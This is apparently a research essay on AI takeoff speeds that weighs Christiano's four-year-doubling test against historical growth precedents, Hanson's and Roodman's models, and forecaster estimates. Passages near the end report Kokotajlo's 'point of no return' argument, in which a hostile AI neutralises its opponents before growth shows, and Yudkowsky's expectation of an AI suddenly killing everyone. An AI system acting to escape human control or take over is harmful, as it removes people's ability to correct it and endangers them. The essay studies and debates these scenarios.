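If the break at the start of farming is real, nobody can dismiss a fast takeoff as unprecedented. Estimating the probability of one from these precedents is much harder, because the answer depends on what one counts, and neither estimate below deserves much trust. World output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BC, and the breaks all belong to one long acceleration, so counting them as one event suggests a rate of about one in 15. Counting only the great economic revolutions, farming and industry, gives one in two, because only farming broke the rule.

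AI Impacts looked for a break at any *n*, but Christiano's headline definition uses only *n* = 1, so even a reliable historical rate of breaks would overstate the chance of a fast takeoff in his sense.

Yudkowsky prefers a precedent from outside economic history, the evolution of humans from chimp-like ancestors, in which a small biological change had enormous consequences. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* converts this into AI time, though it describes the comparison as forced. If 500 million years of animal evolution correspond to the history of AI since 1955, the seven million years between chimps and humans correspond to about one year. A chimp-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so this would be a fast takeoff. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimps for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies will select for usefulness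 at every step. That seems a good reason to give the chimp analogy less weight, but it also shows that how much weight any precedent deserves depends on the argument that AI should resemble it.

### Growth modes

Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, is the best-known account of history as a series of jumps. It fits three periods of steady growth to De Long's figures, with different population estimates before 10,000 BC. Output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The industrial mode hasn't fully taken over in this model, so Hanson put the actual doubling time around 2000 at roughly 15 years.

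He combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* using the formula

*C* = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 this is a simple sum. A higher value means the new mode mostly replaces the old one, which makes the transition sharper. A value near zero means the two help each other, which makes it more gradual. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. For industry he estimates only 0.094, perhaps because better farming freed workers for industry and industry improved farming. His model therefore has one abrupt transition and one gradual one, in line with the doubling test's results.

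Hanson then used past accelerations to estimate what might come next. If the next growth mode speeds up growth as much as the earlier ones did, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He thought such a transition was likely within a century if faster modes are possible.

An abrupt switch to doubling every 2.3 weeks would be a fast takeoff, and a gradual one probably would be too. Hanson didn't apply Christiano's test, but his formula can be used to do so. If the transition is as gentle as industry's and starts from the full industrial pace of doubling every 6.3 years, output grows by about 86% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, just short of the 100% needed to pass. That result is too close to rely on, because Hanson's fitted curve for industry also narrowly fails the general test, while De Long's actual figures pass it. If the transition instead starts from growth of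 3.4% a year, output grows by only about 40%, which clearly fails.

However, this forecast rests on only three accelerations, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The growth rate for the hunting era is also doubtful. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people in about 750,000 BC, but *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports an apparent arithmetical error in the source of that estimate. The source's own assumptions about land area and population density imply 9.65 million people. That is more than twice the usual figure for 10,000 BC, so correcting the error would leave no growth under hunting between those dates.

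### Smooth acceleration

Roodman tries to describe the same history with one equation. It combines the growth term used earlier with a small rate of decay and random shocks. The shocks allow for plagues, wars and inventions that might have come a thousand years sooner or later.

His preferred estimate of the exponent *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Other choices of dates give values from 0.43 to 0.63, and De Long's figures give 0.52. Kremer's older estimate for population was 1.22. All of these are well below 2, the limit above which smooth growth fails the test. Only the estimate for output per person comes close, at 1.70 with a wide margin of error, but Christiano's definition uses total output. With *B* at 0.55 and no shocks, output would more than quadruple in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff would easily count as slow.

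Roodman's long-run curve fits so well on a suitably scaled graph that the agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle ripples", as he writes in his summary for Coefficient Giving. This is weak evidence against a break at the start of farming, because his preferred data begin in 10,000 BC, with the next observation in 5,000 BC, and so contain almost nothing from before farming.

He also fitted the model to data going back to one million BC, and admits that it does not easily produce a million years of near-stasis followed by a few thousand years of explosive growth. By a rough calculation from his estimates, ignoring shocks, an economy of the size he assumes for 300,000 BC should double in about 10,000 years. In his data, each doubling from then until 25,000 BC took about 160,000 years. The smooth curve therefore fits badly in the period that AI Impacts' earlier break depends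 on.

Roodman's model does better on recent centuries, but not perfectly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700 and used it to predict 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of his simulations. The next two observations, for 1870 and 1913, were also above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. A curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047, his median date, implies growth of about 8% in 2025, but the world economy grew by about 3.4%.

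Roodman doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast. He thinks it is reasonable to expect growth of 2.5% a year or less if one looks only at population trends and the record of rich countries, but that the long-run data should make people less sure of this. If growth does settle at 2.5%, there will be no takeoff to classify as slow or fast.

Hanson's account is more convincing for farming, where the average growth rate rose enormously, and Roodman's for the centuries before industry, when growth was already speeding up. Since the two accounts imply opposite results for AI, the forecast depends on which transition AI will resemble.

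### Will AI replace people or work alongside them?

The simple model of AI described earlier has the same form as Christiano's explanation of a possible jump at the start of farming, with human output in place of wild food and AI output in place of crops. If human output grows by 3.4% a year, the boundary between slow and fast takeoff rises slightly, from AI output tripling every year to it growing about 3.3-fold every year. The table gives results for several growth rates, assuming AI is a perfect substitute for human labour.

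| Annual growth in AI output | AI share of world output when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | No one-year doubling occurs | – | – |
| 3 times | 49% | 122% | Slow |
| 4 times | 33% | 69% | Fast |
| 24 times | 4% | 19% | Fast |

In the first row, where AI output only doubles every year, the world economy never quite doubles in one year. It still breaks Christiano's general rule at *n* = 2, because it doubles in two years without having doubled in the previous eight. Perfect substitution tends to produce a break at some *n*, as it may have done with farming, and the growth rate of AI output determines which *n*.

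In a reply about this model, apparently from early 2023, Christiano raised his probability of fast takeoff to 40–50%. By then he had become less worried about extremely abrupt scenarios, which he put below 10%. He placed most of the rest near the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, where a small change in the growth rate or the method of measurement would change which side a scenario falls on.

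He gave about a 30% chance that the limited length of the tasks AI could complete alone, one cause of complementarity between people and AI, would be enough to make takeoff unambiguously slow. A commenter disagreed because they thought complementarity was low enough to ignore, but said slow takeoff would seem likely to them if they changed their mind about this.

The precedents are probably most useful for distinguishing two kinds of AI. AI that needs people for part of every job is more like industry, which passed the test. AI that can do whole jobs competes with people as farming competed with hunting, so a break would be much less surprising. We can't tell from the historical record how long the first kind will last before the second arrives.

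Measuring the growth of AI output is difficult too. A study summarised in the newsletter Import AI found that US AI computing capacity more than tripled each year. After adjusting for better algorithms and lower prices, the study estimated that AI output grew by about 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025, or roughly 24-fold each year. The growth in computing capacity is close to Christiano's boundary, and the estimated growth in output is far beyond it. But a large fall in the price of a given level of performance doesn't mean that people get 24 times as much value from AI, and the study also notes that the sector is growing slowly in money terms according to conventional statistics.

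Christiano anticipated this problem. He thought takeoff would probably be fast on some measures of output and slow on others, depending mainly on how one values AI research compared with other intellectual work. He thought takeoff would very likely be slow if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI transformed the economy. If revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions by then, he thought the result would depend on how one values speculative investment in AI.

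### Is output the right thing to measure?

Kokotajlo, the AI Impacts doublings page's main author, argued later in 2020 that people interested in AI risk should pay less attention to world output. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different capabilities and take different amounts of time to follow. A useful product may need years to spread through the world economy, while a hostile AI system only has to neutralise its opponents.

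Christiano had compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution sped up by a factor of 10 to 100. Kokotajlo replied that Europeans did much of their conquering before world output accelerated. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Somebody watching world output would have noticed the change about 150 years too late. Kokotajlo called his own analogy far from perfect, and later wrote that he took seriously an objection Christiano had raised to it.

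Research on earlier technologies gives his argument some support. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt point out that inventions such as the steam engine and the computer required costly restructuring, so they may have reduced output at first. Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies, and could deploy them widely in the months or years before much better systems existed.

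Kokotajlo objects to how the historical finding is used, not to the finding itself. If he is right, an economy could pass Christiano's test after people had already lost control, so the slow takeoff would have given them no useful warning. An economy could also fail the test even though AI capabilities improved gradually enough for people to prepare.

Yudkowsky went further in September 2021, writing that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before an AI converted the solar system into something else, if that conversion counts as economic output. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world output close to its trend until then, but neither would hold back an AI that could build its own advanced machinery.

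The farming precedent offers little support for the idea that the world can be transformed with no visible change beforehand. Farming spread through ordinary production over thousands of years, and people at the time could see it happening. The precedent is evidence that output can accelerate by more than a factor of four between doublings, which is all that Christiano's definition of fast takeoff requires.

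### Where the economy stands now

At 3.4% a year, world output takes about 21 years to double. Christiano's slow takeoff requires growth to average 19% a year for four years. The economy has never come close to this, so the test is still open. If a one-year doubling began in January 2031, the takeoff would count as slow only if output had doubled in the four years from January 2027. The sooner someone expects superintelligence to transform the economy, the less time there is for a four-year doubling first.

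In a December 2024 comment, a writer who was apparently Kokotajlo still expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition and thought recent progress had made it more likely. The comment argued that superintelligence would double output in a year or less, and that if it was only a few years away, weaker systems wouldn't have time to spread through the economy and double it first. Another commenter thought the economy was almost exactly on the boundary between slow and fast takeoff, using the market value of the chipmaker Nvidia as a very loose proxy for the wealth that AI creates. By this measure, takeoff would be slow if Nvidia's value kept doubling or tripling every year, and fast if it quadrupled.

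Forecasters have moved in the same direction. In early 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave slow takeoff a 69% probability, down about four points since the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano. By 2025 it was 57%. On a related Metaculus question, 92 forecasters gave only a 43% chance that world output would double within any four-year interval before 2050. A one-year doubling would also count, so the 43% covers fast takeoffs as well as slow ones. Unless the two groups of forecasters disagree, the 57% must either be conditional on a takeoff happening or include takeoffs after 2050.
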